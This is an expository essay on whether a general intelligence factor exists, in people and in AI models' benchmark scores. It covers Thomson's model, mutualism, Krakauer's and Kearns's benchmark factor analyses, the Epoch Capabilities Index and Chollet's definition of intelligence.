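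None of this shows why the scores go together. In *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007), the statistician Cosma Shalizi imagines a score that combines IQ, physical fitness and good looks. It might predict success in life better than IQ alone, since all three help, but nobody would conclude that one hidden cause produces them.

### The causal reading and its rivals

According to the causal reading of g, one real capacity makes the scores rise and fall together. Science News' *Essence of g* recounts that Spearman thought of this capacity as "mental energy". Later psychologists proposed that it was the speed or efficiency of the brain, or a particular network of brain regions. If the causal reading is right, having more of this capacity makes a person better at mathematics, languages and everything else that draws on it.

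The correlations fit this reading, but they may also fit others. Van der Maas (2006) quotes the statistician David Bartholomew's warning that, even when the data look just as they would if g existed, "some other mechanism could have produced the correlation".

Godfrey Thomson, a psychologist based in Scotland, found such a mechanism in 1914, according to *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* (Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn, 2009). He suggested that the mind has a great many small elements, which he called bonds, and that each test uses some of them. A bond could be a piece of knowledge, a habit of thought or something inherited.

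Suppose there are 100 elements. Each varies in strength from person to person by the same amount, and strength in one doesn't predict strength in another. Test A uses 64 elements and test B uses 25, each set chosen at random. A person's score on a test is the sum of their strengths in the elements it uses.

Each of the 25 elements in test B has a 64 percent chance of also being in test A. The tests therefore share 16 elements on average, and only these shared elements make the scores correlate. If each element has a variance of 1, the covariance of the two scores (the amount they vary together) is 16. Test A scores have a variance of 64 and a standard deviation of 8, and test B scores have a variance of 25 and a standard deviation of 5. Dividing the covariance by the product of the standard deviations gives the correlation, 16/40 = 0.40.

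The same calculation works for any number of elements N. If two tests use fractions p and q of them, they share pqN elements on average, and the correlation is

pqN / (√(pN) × √(qN)) = √(pq).

This is √p times √q, a product of one number for each test, which is the pattern a single general factor would produce. On that factor, test A would have a loading of √0.64 = 0.8 and test B a loading of √0.25 = 0.5. A third test that used 36 elements would have a loading of 0.6, and so would correlate at 0.48 with A and 0.30 with B. Someone who saw only these correlations could extract a general factor, even though the elements are all independent.

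The overlap in any one draw may differ from its average. With 100 elements, tests A and B will often share 14 or 18 instead of 16, which would make the correlation 0.35 or 0.45. With 10,000 elements and the same fractions, the correlation would rarely differ from 0.40 by more than 0.01. So the pattern becomes more regular as the mind becomes more complicated. The economist Robin Hanson has similarly remarked that a g factor would appear even if the mind consisted of independent modules.

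Tredoux (2025, *A Gaggle of g's*) defends Spearman and objects that Thomson has only divided general ability into smaller parts. In Thomson's model, any element can help with any test, so each one is already a small general ability. Tredoux also objects that the model leaves out how the mind organises its elements. A hard problem may need several steps in the right order, and adding more elements won't put the steps in order.

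Tredoux is right that the model contains something general to measure. Test A's loading of 0.8 is exactly its correlation with the sum of all 100 elements, so the general factor in this model is a person's total. But a total doesn't cause its parts, just as a family's wealth, which is the sum of its house, savings and car, doesn't produce the car. *Measuring mental capacity* concludes that Thomson's model and Spearman's are statistically indistinguishable, even though they imply radically different accounts of how the brain works.

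Johnson and colleagues' finding that different batteries give the same general factor doesn't decide between them either. If all the tests draw at random from the same elements, two tests from different batteries also correlate at √(pq), and the batteries' general factors coincide. *Is Psychometric g a Myth?* argues that if g were only a sum of the abilities a battery happened to use, different batteries would give different factors. That would be true if each battery drew on its own part of the mind.

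Another rival is mutualism, which van der Maas and his colleagues proposed in *A dynamical model of general intelligence* (2006). In their model, abilities strengthen one another during childhood. For example, a child with a large vocabulary finds reading easier, and the child learns more words by reading.

A simple version of mutualism with two abilities shows how it produces a correlation. Suppose each child has separate capacities for vocabulary and reading, and the two capacities are unrelated and vary equally. Each ability ends up at its own capacity plus a fraction m of the level the other reaches. The correlation between the final levels is then 2m/(1 + m²). If m is 0.2, the correlation is 0.38, even though the capacities are uncorrelated. *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously* (van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom, 2014) concludes that if mutualism is correct,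 g is only an index with no causal role, and it is useless to look for it in the genes or the brain.

Process overlap theory, which Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway put forward in 2016, is closer to Thomson's idea. Each test uses several mental processes, and different tests use overlapping sets. Unlike Thomson's elements, the processes are not all alike. Some, such as those that control attention, are needed for many kinds of test, while others are used only for verbal or only for spatial tasks. A weak general process can hold a person back on many tests, so the scores correlate even though no single process is g.

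### Gould and the charge of reification

In *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould accused believers in g of reification, or mistaking an abstraction for a thing. He said researchers had calculated a number from a table of correlations and then talked about it as if it were something in the head.

Gould also argued that the mathematics does not require g. Suppose a battery has some verbal tests and some spatial ones. A researcher can describe the scores with a general factor and a second factor that separates people who are better at the verbal tests from people who are better at the spatial ones. A verbal factor and a spatial factor can describe the same scores just as well, without a general factor.

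Intelligence researchers reply that the general factor, g, reappears one level up. If people who are good at verbal tests also tend to be good at spatial tests, the verbal and spatial factors correlate, and that correlation yields a general factor above them. The American psychologist Louis Thurstone claimed in 1938 to have found seven independent abilities. *Is Psychometric g a Myth?* reports that Spearman and Hans Eysenck reanalysed his data and found that the abilities were correlated. Thurstone later accepted that a hierarchy with g at the top might be the best description.

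Tredoux replies instead that he sees nothing wrong with reification, since scientists often infer things they can't observe. He adds that Thomson's followers reify many things rather than one when they replace g with bonds.

These replies show that g doesn't just result from how someone chose to describe the data, and that a hidden cause is a reasonable hypothesis, but they don't show that such a cause exists. In a passage Tredoux quotes, Thomson suggested that factors might be no more real than an average or a cost-of-living index. He still thought g could be useful, and he acted on that view. According to *An intelligent Scotland*, his one-room research group in Edinburgh sent out more than a million tests in a single year.

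### Shalizi's statistical critique

Shalizi objects that finding a general factor tells us almost nothing new once we know that the correlations are positive. Any set of positively correlated variables must have a leading factor that correlates positively with all of them. He gives the example of a data set on cars, where price, engine size, weight, length and several other features rise together while fuel economy falls. The leading factor is roughly the size of the car, which is a useful summary of these features but not their cause.

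The factor will usually also account for much of the variance. Shalizi generated random positive correlations between five imaginary tests and repeated this a thousand times. On average, one factor accounted for 47 percent of the variance, well within the range for real intelligence tests.

He also built a version of Thomson's model with 11 tests, 1,000 imaginary people and 2,766 independent abilities. Only three of these abilities contributed to every test. A single factor still accounted for 48 percent of the variance, and the scores passed a standard check of whether one factor was enough. Other runs gave weaker factors, which accounted for 29 percent of the variance on average.

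Finally, Shalizi suspects that test designers partly create the positive correlations. If psychologists accept a new intelligence test only when its scores correlate with those of older tests, the accepted tests are bound to correlate.

*Is Psychometric g a Myth?* answers this last point with batteries whose designers did not want to measure g. These include the revised Woodcock-Johnson and the CAS, which was built to measure four separate mental processes. When other researchers analysed the CAS in 2001, they found a large general factor that they could not distinguish statistically from the one in a later Woodcock-Johnson battery. In the study by Johnson and colleagues, all 861 correlations between the 42 tests were positive, including those between tests by different designers.

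This is a good answer to the charge of circularity. A general factor follows mathematically from positive correlations, but the mathematics doesn't explain why the correlations are positive, and the designers of these batteries did not try to make them so. The positive manifold is a fact about people that any theory of intelligence has to explain. However, Thomson's model and mutualism also explain it, so the answer does not support the causal reading over them.

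Defenders of g point to other evidence, especially from genetics. Shalizi replies that a sum of heritable things is heritable. Height and the level of a certain fat in the blood both depend partly on genes, so their sum would too, even though it would be meaningless. Likewise, if each of Thomson's elements is partly inherited, so is their total.

Shalizi claims only that factor analysis is no evidence for a single cause. He does not claim to have ruled one out, and he compares factor analysis to a stopped clock, which may happen to show the right time. He also admits that his simulated scores pass a check for fit to a single factor that real test batteries fail. He offers his model to show what independent causes can do, not as a serious account of the mind.

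### Differences between people and abilities within a mind

Whatever the right explanation is, g describes how people differ, so it cannot measure how many things a mind can do. Suppose everyone in a town learned to juggle equally well overnight. Each of them could do one more thing, but the general factor would not change, because a skill that does not vary cannot correlate with anything. Like an IQ score, a g score only places a person within a group. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) describes the study of how minds work in general and the study of how people differ as two branches of psychology that are still largely separate.

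The strength of the factor also depends on who takes the tests. Suppose two scores each consist of a shared general part with a variance of 1 and a separate specific part with a variance of 1. They correlate at 1/2 = 0.5. If a university admits only students with similar general ability, cutting the variance of the general part to 0.25, the correlation among its students is only 0.25/1.25 = 0.2, even though nobody's ability has changed.

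The psychologist J. P. Guilford reported in 1964 that up to a quarter of the correlations between his tests were not different from zero. *Is Psychometric g a Myth?* points out that his subjects were mostly university students, and that all the correlations were positive in a later analysis that corrected for their narrow range of ability. Spearman had already noticed lower correlations among students at Columbia University, which he attributed to their freedom to concentrate on the subjects they needed. A factor found in one population may therefore be weaker in another or take a different form.

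A correlation between abilities across people also doesn't show that raising one ability in one person would raise the others. Families with large kitchens tend to have large cars, but extending the kitchen doesn't make the car bigger. To predict the effects of training, we need to know why the abilities are correlated, and the proposed explanations differ.

Whether a course that improves a child's vocabulary also improves their reading depends on what causes the correlations. If a single capacity causes them and the course doesn't change that capacity, the child's reading will not improve as a result. In the simple version of mutualism, with m at 0.2, raising the child's capacity for vocabulary by 10 points eventually raises vocabulary by 10.4 points and reading by 2.1. In Thomson's model, the effect depends on which elements the course strengthens. Adding one point to each of the 25 elements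 in test B raises the score on B by 25 and the score on A by about 16. If the course strengthens only elements that A doesn't use, the score on A doesn't change.

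## What AI test scores show: a common factor and uneven abilities

A positive manifold in people is not evidence of one in machines. To look for one, researchers treat each language model as a test-taker and each benchmark (a fixed set of questions and a scoring rule) as a test. They calculate the correlations between benchmark scores and extract a common factor, much as Spearman did with schoolboys' scores.

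### One large factor

David Ilić and Gilles Gignac published the best-known study of this kind in 2024. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) reports that they began with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and removed redundant ones, leaving 591. Scores on the 12 benchmarks correlated at 0.73 on average, and one general factor accounted for about 66 percent of the variance. Ilić and Gignac had expected the benchmarks to fall into groups like those in human tests, such as reasoning, quantitative knowledge, and reading and writing, but no statistical model with such groups fitted the data.

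*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports that Ilić and Gignac preferred to describe the models' performance as achievement rather than intelligence, because the benchmarks mostly reflected crystallized intelligence, or accumulated knowledge, and gave little evidence of fluid intelligence.

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) analyzed newer models in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, using the scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks. One factor accounted for 75 percent of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading on it above 0.76. It was also the only factor larger than would be expected from random data.

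David Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* uses far fewer models and reports an even larger share, with the first principal component accounting for 90 percent of the variance. Krakauer collected published scores for 39 models, but only 19 had results on all five of his main benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science.

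Much of that figure reflects when the models were released. Newer models are better at nearly everything, which alone would make the scores correlate. Shoe size and vocabulary similarly correlate among schoolchildren because both increase with age. To remove this effect, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and kept only each model's distance above or below the line. All ten correlations between these distances were still positive, and the first component accounted for 77 percent of their variance. A model that scored above the trend in arithmetic therefore tended to score above it in science too.

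Krakauer's 77 percent is for a principal component, while the other two figures are for a common factor, so they can't be compared directly. His detrended scores correlate at 0.71 on average. If all the correlations were equal, a common factor would account for 71 percent of the variance, between Ilić and Gignac's 66 percent and the 75 percent of Haznitrama and colleagues. The three results are therefore closer than the headline figures, although only Krakauer removed the trend.

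In an earlier study, Burnell and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models and, as Kearns describes, settled on three factors, which they called language modelling, reasoning and comprehension. The statistical fit was poor, which they blamed on the small sample. Comprehension correlated at 0.43 with language modelling and at 0.51 with reasoning, so there could still be a general factor above the three, as in Carroll's hierarchy of human abilities.

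### Is the factor getting weaker?

Krakauer claims that the factor was strongest in 2023 and early 2024, then weakened as laboratories began to specialize. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92 percent of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64 percent among those released from September 2024 onwards.

But the earlier group has eight models and the later one has four. With only four models, a single unusual one can change every correlation, and Krakauer acknowledges that his significance test cannot be applied to so few. He also ran a cumulative analysis, adding models one at a time in order of release. The first component stayed above 90 percent throughout and ended at 93.3 percent, which gives no sign of a collapse. However, this analysis could miss a recent change, because the weak early models remain in the sample and keep the correlations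 high.

Krakauer's better evidence comes from comparing seven models from the earlier period with seven released between April and September 2024, using all five benchmarks. The share fell from 92 to 77 percent. He argues that release dates can't explain this fall, because the models within each period came out only a few months apart. But the earlier period lasted 13 months and the later one six. He estimates that scores in competition mathematics rose by 34 points a year, or about 37 points over the earlier period and 17 over the later one. Differences in release date would therefore have inflated the earlier figure more.

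The later models may also have been more alike, which would weaken the correlations, as it does among students at a selective university. The average benchmark score rose from 59 to 80 percent between the two periods, so the later models had less room to differ. If five tests all correlate equally at r, the first component accounts for (1 + 4r)/5 of the variance. A share of 92 percent then corresponds to a correlation of 0.90, and 77 percent to 0.71. Without any laboratory specializing, the correlation would fall that far if the spread of general ability among the models shrank by a little under half and everything else stayed the same.

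Krakauer also reports that gains in one ability come at the expense of others. He removed the general factor from the five benchmark scores and correlated what was left. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, and the average was −0.24.

A calculation that is not in Krakauer's paper shows why this average means little. The five benchmarks have almost equal loadings, so removing the factor is nearly the same as subtracting each model's average standardized score from its five scores. After that subtraction, each model's five remainders add up to zero. If each remainder has variance v and each pair has an average covariance c, the variance of their sum is 5v + 20c. Since the sum is always zero, its variance is also zero, so c = −v/4. The average correlation is therefore −0.25, almost exactly what Krakauer found. Scores made up of only a general part and random noise would give the same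 result.

The individual correlations are more informative than their average. After Krakauer removed the factor, competition mathematics and graduate science correlated at +0.59, and school arithmetic and programming at +0.53, while arithmetic and science correlated at −0.80. These values are far enough from −0.25 to suggest two clusters of benchmarks, though the sample is only 19 models. When Krakauer removed only the trend over time, arithmetic and science still correlated at +0.47, so the −0.80 doesn't show that a model has to give up arithmetic to get better at science.

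He also claims that the factor "rotated" when a model called DeepSeek V3 entered the sample, meaning that the benchmarks now contribute to it in different proportions. The angle was 6.4 degrees, which has a cosine of 0.994, where 1 would mean identical proportions. A general score calculated with the new weights would rank most models as the old one did.

There is good evidence for a strong common factor in these benchmarks, but only weak evidence that it is shrinking. Models may well have become more specialized since 2024, but showing this would require data on many more models, with general ability varying about as much among the newer ones as among the older.

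### How scores can rise together without a single ability

A common factor in models' scores need not come from one ability inside the models. Companies decide what goes into a model, how large it is and which tests it should pass, and each decision can affect many scores at once.

Language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text. Suppose a company adds 1,000 chemistry exams and 1,000 law exams to the training data of every new model. Chemistry and law scores both rise with each release and correlate strongly across releases, even if training on chemistry questions doesn't help with legal ones. If the company then stops adding law exams, the law score levels off while the chemistry score keeps rising. A forecaster who thought the correlation came from the models themselves, rather than from the company's choice of training data, would have expected both scores to keep rising.

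Laboratories also know which benchmarks their customers and competitors watch, and they work on all of them. Krakauer points out that this feedback has no counterpart in human testing. A decathlete trains for ten events because they are all in the competition, and her results improve together partly for that reason. This doesn't show that she has also improved at swimming.

Computing power has a broader effect. A larger model trained on more text gets better at predicting internet text in general, which includes chemistry, law, arithmetic and jokes. Differences in size could therefore produce a common factor on their own, which Kearns set out to test.

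His Oxford master's thesis is about construct validity, or whether a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. Two mathematics benchmarks should correlate with each other, and more strongly than either does with a history quiz. If every benchmark correlates equally with every other, the scores cannot show that models have a separate mathematical ability. A strong general factor therefore makes it harder to label the abilities beneath it.

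Kearns used 4,395 freely available models and 19 groups of questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a benchmark whose tasks range from counting objects to detecting sarcasm. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64. He then estimated how well a model of a given size, measured by the number of parameters, should do on each task and subtracted that estimate from its actual score. The average correlation fell to 0.48. Size accounts for part of the common factor, but models that did better than expected for their size on one task still tended to do so on others.

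Kearns nonetheless concludes that the general factor is best explained as a stand-in for size. In a conventional analysis of his data, one factor accounted for 72 percent of the variance that the tasks shared. His preferred analysis, which includes size and uses an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line, produced two large factors, with 41 and 36 percent, and a smaller one with 14. But he got almost the same result, 41, 37 and 14 percent, when he used the curve without including size, so the split came from the curve rather than from the information about size.

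The two large factors both correlate with model size, so they probably correlate with each other too. If so, a general factor could reappear at a higher level, as it did with Thurstone's separate abilities.

Even if the common factor came entirely from model size, size would be a real common cause. Making a model larger would raise its scores on many tasks, as the causal reading predicts. But developers choose a model's size, and its effect on each task depends on what the model is trained on.

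Thomson's explanation of human scores, in which tests draw on overlapping sets of independent elements, could also apply to AI scores. Almost every benchmark requires a model to read English, follow instructions and give its answer in the right format. A model that does these things badly loses marks on almost every benchmark.

Benchmark scores alone can't distinguish between these explanations, because all of them predict positive correlations. A laboratory could test them by training two otherwise identical models, giving one extra training in chemistry, and checking whether that model also scores higher in law.

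### The Epoch Capabilities Index

When benchmark scores correlate strongly, it makes sense to combine them into one score. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks progress in AI, does this with its Epoch Capabilities Index. The main difficulty is that models from different years have rarely been tested on the same benchmarks. Laboratories stop using a benchmark when every new model scores nearly full marks, and the harder benchmarks that replace it did not exist when the older models came out.

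Epoch's solution resembles the way psychologists compare pupils who sat different exams. Each model gets one number, its capability C. Each benchmark gets two, its difficulty D and a slope a, which determines how quickly scores rise as capability passes the difficulty. The predicted score is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

If a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the predicted score is 50 percent. The score approaches zero when capability is far below difficulty and 100 percent when it is far above. Epoch estimates the numbers for all models and benchmarks together, choosing those that bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared through other models that were tested on some of the same benchmarks as each of them. Tennis fans do something similar when they compare players of different generations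 through opponents who faced both.

The units are arbitrary. Epoch set them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. In its article *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch gives GPT-4, released in March 2023, a score of 125.8. Its September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra gives that model 167. According to Epoch's trend analysis from the same month, the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

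Only differences between scores on the index are meaningful, because the scale has no true zero. GPT-6 Astra's score of 167 therefore does not make it a third more capable than GPT-4. The same difference in the index can produce a large or small gap in results, depending on the benchmark. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, the formula predicts 8 percent for GPT-4, 50 percent for GPT-5 and 85 percent for GPT-6 Astra. On a much easier benchmark, all three might score above 95 percent.

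### What one score predicts and what it hides

A single score can predict a model's results on similar tests well. Kearns describes a study by Ruan and colleagues (2024) that used seven benchmark scores for each of 77 models. The first principal component accounted for about 80 percent of the variance in the scores. Using the first three components, they could estimate from weaker models how stronger ones would do on complex tasks outside the seven benchmarks. These estimates were better than ones based on computing power or model size.

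In Kearns's own data, models' scores on other tasks predicted their performance much better than their size did. He left out one of the 19 tasks at a time and tried to predict how the top fifth of models scored on it. Predictions based on size alone had an average squared error of 3.56 on a transformed scale. The error was 1.47 using principal components from the other tasks and 1.16 using his own factors, although the difference between these two methods was not statistically significant.

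The errors varied greatly from task to task, however. With Kearns's own method, the error was 0.08 for questions about a table of penguins but 5.88 for working out from a list of someone's movements when they could have done something. Both tasks are multiple choice and come from the same benchmark. Forecasting persuasion from benchmark questions means extrapolating much further.

Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models three tests adapted from ones that neuropsychologists use on people. The models had to complete a pattern in a grid of figures, search boxes for hidden tokens without opening any box needlessly, and sort cards by a rule that changed without warning. Their average score on these tests correlated at 0.86 with their average on 11 standard benchmarks, so models that did well on the benchmarks also tended to do well on these quite different tests. But the benchmark average barely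 predicted scores on the pattern test when it used images, where the correlation was only 0.09.

The Epoch index cannot show such exceptions because it gives each model a single capability score and treats every departure from the predicted benchmark scores as error. A model that is very good at mathematics and poor with images gets a score somewhere in the middle. The index also leaves out any ability that no benchmark tests.

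### A strong factor with large gaps

A model's abilities can be at quite different levels even when the common factor is high. Here are the scores of five imaginary models and a typical adult on three tests.

| | Chemistry | Law | Spatial puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 50 | 40 | 5 |
| Model 2 | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| Model 3 | 70 | 60 | 15 |
| Model 4 | 80 | 70 | 20 |
| Model 5 | 90 | 80 | 25 |
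| Typical adult | 30 | 30 | 90 |

Among the five models, every pair of tests correlates at exactly 1, and one factor accounts for all the variance. Yet Model 5 scores 60 points above the adult in chemistry and 65 below on the puzzles. Calculating a correlation involves subtracting each test's average and dividing by its spread, so the result doesn't show whether scores are high or low. A correlation of 1 means only that the models rank in the same order on both tests, with proportional gaps between them.

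Scores can become more uneven as models improve. The gap between chemistry and puzzles is 45 points for Model 1 and 65 points for Model 5. If the pattern continued, a model with full marks in chemistry would still score only 30 on the puzzles. The common factor is a good reason to expect progress on both tests, but a model far above people on one can still be far below them on the other.

An ability profile shows such gaps directly. Hendrycks and colleagues scored both GPT-4 and GPT-5 on ten components worth ten points each. GPT-5 scored 57 percent overall.

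| Component | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total more than doubled in about two and a half years, but three components did not change. Mathematics and on-the-spot reasoning together contributed 13 of the 30 points gained. A reader who saw only the totals could not tell that GPT-5 was no better than GPT-4 at storing new information, and might wrongly trust it to learn a company's procedures over several months.

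Hendrycks and colleagues took the profile's components from a theory of human abilities, and Kearns argues that researchers can't simply apply such theories to language models. Components that are coherent in people might not be coherent in machines. A profile with ten scores shows more than a single total, but each score is still an average, so "visual processing" could cover one task that a model does perfectly and another that it cannot do at all.

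Haznitrama and colleagues found a gap of this kind within one ability. In their box-searching test, a perfect score requires finding every token without a single avoidable mistake, such as reopening a box already found empty. The models received a full record of their earlier moves, so they didn't have to remember anything. GPT-5 scored 0.631 when it received the boxes only as images and 0.989 when the researchers added a description in words, although the description contained no new information about the state of the game.

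Eleven people took the same test. They averaged 0.900 from memory and 0.981 with a record of their moves, and their scores did not differ significantly between images and text. The people mainly had trouble remembering, while the models had trouble using information that was already in front of them. The sample of people is small, and newer models may handle images better, but the same score on a test of "working memory" could clearly have meant different things for a person and for one of these models.

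Some models were also inconsistent from one attempt to the next. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, averaged 0.41 over three identical runs of the easier image version, with a standard deviation of 0.38. An average over tasks also hides this variation, which can matter a lot to a user who gets only one attempt.

### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human-like patterns of strength and weakness "familiar intelligence". They expect AI to have "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman performance in some areas with subhuman performance in others. Even within one area, a system may show superhuman insight and then make a mistake that few people would make.

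They build on the work of the philosopher Susan Schneider, who describes chatbots as "savant systems", meaning systems that exceed ordinary human ability in at least one respect and fall short of it in others. Such a system is too versatile to count as narrow, but it is neither human-like nor superintelligent. Schneider warns that people who expect AI to become just like us before it overtakes us could be caught off guard. A model might do a chemist's hardest work while still failing at something a child can do, and anyone waiting for those failures to stop would react too late.

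If there were a single scale of intelligence, a system on its way to superintelligence would have to pass the human level. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare this to climbing a mountain, where every climber who reaches the top has passed the three-quarter mark, though not necessarily by the same path. But they deny that the mountain has a well-defined summit or three-quarter mark, because any formula that combines all abilities into one number has equally plausible rivals that would give very different results.

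If abilities vary separately, an error that no human would make reveals a blind spot and little else, whereas on a single scale it might seem to put a system below every human. For example, researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that a person sees no difference, yet an image-recognition program labels it as something else entirely. Critics have taken such failures as proof that the program never understood what it was looking at. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite experiments by Ilyas and colleagues (2019) showing that these programs respond consistently to real features of the image that people can't see, and they compare the mistakes to optical illusions, which nobody takes as proof that people lack general intelligence. The same reasoning about separate abilities lies behind their doubts about language models' high IQ scores.

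Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that reducing intelligence to one scale loses much information if the correlations between abilities are weak. They cite the psychologist Howard Gardner's claim that different intellectual skills correlate poorly in people. The positive manifold counts against that claim, and factor studies of language models have found correlations at least as strong as those in people. A single scale therefore loses rather little information when it is used to rank models on standard benchmarks.

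Their argument is stronger where it concerns levels instead of rankings. The five imaginary models could be placed on a single line without losing any information, and each would still be a savant. Their ranks would not show where they exceed people and where they fall short. The argument is also stronger for abilities outside the usual benchmarks, as the correlation of 0.09 for image patterns suggests. One can therefore accept that models share a strong common factor and still agree that their intelligence is strange.

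### Measuring generality instead

In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) propose evaluating models by generality instead of intelligence. By generality they mean how broadly and reliably a model performs. They want to drop the common assumptions that some fixed set of tasks represents intelligence and that a hidden property called intelligence explains success on those tasks. They argue that if overlap in what the tasks demand can explain why scores correlate, Occam's razor gives us no reason to add a hidden property.

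They illustrate this with three engineers who each design a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. One trains the robot on all three games and succeeds. Another trains it only on handball and badminton, so it fails at polo. The third assumes that a single "athletic intelligence" lies behind all three games and fails because, according to Dhar and colleagues, no such quantity can meet the games' conflicting demands.

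The example proves less than Dhar and colleagues intend. The successful robot learns something "that transfers flexibly across all tasks", which sounds very much like what the third engineer was looking for. They stipulate that one engineer finds it and the other doesn't. They are more convincing when they say that an evaluator can measure broad performance without deciding what causes it, just as a buyer can check that a car starts on cold mornings without knowing anything about engines.

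Dhar and colleagues also define generality in two ways. The first is a model's expected performance over a distribution of tasks. This is just average performance, and like Legg and Hutter's measure, it depends on how the tasks are weighted. Dhar and colleagues explain that such an average is not enough because two models can have the same average even though one fails only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest ones.

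So they introduce a second definition, which they take from earlier work by Hernández-Orallo and others. They arrange tasks by difficulty h and write ψ(h) for the model's average success at that difficulty. If h̄ is the average difficulty of the tasks on which it succeeds, the spread S of its successes is given by

S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh,

and generality is 1/S. The idea behind it is sensible. If a model does everything up to a certain difficulty and nothing beyond it, a user who knows how hard a task is also knows whether to rely on the model. If its successes are scattered, with some trivial failures and some brilliant results, difficulty is a poor guide.

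But the formula is not enough on its own to measure how general a system is. Suppose system A solves every task up to difficulty 1 and system B solves every task up to difficulty 4, and neither solves anything harder. B can do everything A can and much more, yet the formula gives A a generality of about 3.5 and B only 0.43, because B's successes cover a wider range of difficulty. A third system that solves just 1 percent of the tasks up to difficulty 1, and nothing else, would score about 35. An evaluator would have to report at least one more number, for how much the system can do.

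The formula also needs a scale of difficulty that applies to every system. Dhar and colleagues base theirs on the resources a task requires, but those resources depend on what is doing the task. A person can easily pick out a friend in a crowd but struggles to multiply two 50-digit numbers, and the reverse is true of a calculator. If the scale were based on human effort, a strange intelligence would seem to fail at random. Its results might form an orderly pattern on a scale based on its own effort, but then we could no longer compare its generality with ours.

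## Intelligence as the ability to learn new tasks

A system can do well on a test because it learns fast, because it has practised on millions of similar questions, or because its developers wrote the answers into it. The score may be the same in each case, but only the fast learner has much chance on a new kind of test. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet bases his definition of intelligence on this difference. He regards skill as only the product of intelligence, and thinks developers can raise a system's skill as much as they like with built-in knowledge or training data. He defines intelligence as "the rate at which a learner turns its experience and priors into new skills", where priors are what the learner knew beforehand.

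### The quantities in Chollet's definition

Chollet separates the system that learns from the "skill program" it produces. If software trains neural networks to play games, the software is the intelligent system, and a finished network that plays one game is a skill program. In the training phase, the system receives situations from a task, responds, gets feedback and updates itself. In the evaluation phase, the last skill program responds to new situations without further help from the system.

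The intelligence of a system over a chosen scope of tasks is then

I = average over tasks T of [ ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E) ].

The scope is the set of tasks that somebody values and the system can learn. For each task, θ is the level of skill that counts as solving it, and ω is the value of solving it. C is a curriculum, one possible sequence of training situations and feedback, and p(C) is its probability. The sum covers only the curricula that bring the system up to θ, so a system loses credit if it learns the task from some curricula but not others.

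The remaining quantities compare information with the shortest program that solves the task. Like Legg and Hutter, Chollet measures a program's length in bits on a fixed universal computer. Suppose the shortest program is 1,000 bits long.

P is prior knowledge, the share of the solution that the system has before training. If it already has 300 of the solution's 1,000 bits, P is 0.3. Knowledge unrelated to the task barely counts, so a chess learner isn't penalized for knowing the capitals of Europe.

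E is experience. To calculate it, Chollet adds up the data at each training step that is both relevant to the solution and new to the system, then divides the total by the same 1,000 bits. A repeated lesson counts again if the learner didn't absorb it the first time, so E can be far greater than 1.

GD, the generalization difficulty, measures how different the new situations are from the training. Chollet gives the example of labelled points on a line, with "false" at −0.75 and "true" at 0.15. A short rule, "positive numbers are true", fits both points but fails on the next one, −0.1, which is also true. A longer program that stores the old points and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right. GD is the share of the solution that someone would still have to write if they already had the system in its initial state and the simplest program that was perfect in training. If GD is zero,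 that simple program is already good enough, and the task adds nothing to the system's intelligence, however well the system performs.

### Two learners with the same skill

Suppose two systems reach the same skill at the same task, one after 100 examples and the other after 10,000. Each starts with 100 of the solution's 1,000 bits, so P is 0.1, and each example contains 8 relevant bits that the system still lacks. The first system absorbs all 8, and its experience totals 800 bits, or 0.8 times the solution's length. The second absorbs about one percent of them, and its experience totals 80,000 bits, or 80 times the solution's length. GD is 0.5 for both.

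| | P | E | GD | GD / (P + E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First system, 100 examples | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.56 |
| Second system, 10,000 examples | 0.1 | 80 | 0.5 | 0.0062 |
| First system with 950 bits built in | 0.95 | 0 or more | at most 0.05 | at most 0.053 |
| First system with 995 bits built in | 0.995 | 0 or more | at most 0.005 | at most 0.0050 |

With equal prior knowledge, the first system scores 89 times as high as the second. (The real gap would probably be larger, because 10,000 examples usually leave less to generalize than 100 do.)

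Suppose that engineers had built 950 bits of the solution into the first system, and that it still needed its 100 examples. This knowledge lowers the system's score in two ways. P rises to 0.95, and GD can't exceed 0.05 because at most 50 bits remain to be written. The score falls by a factor of at least ten, but the first system still ranks above the second. If the engineers had built in 995 bits, the first system would rank below the second, even though it needed only a hundredth as many examples. Similarly, a Spanish speaker who passes an Italian exam after 100 hours may be a worse learner of languages than a Finn who needs 500.

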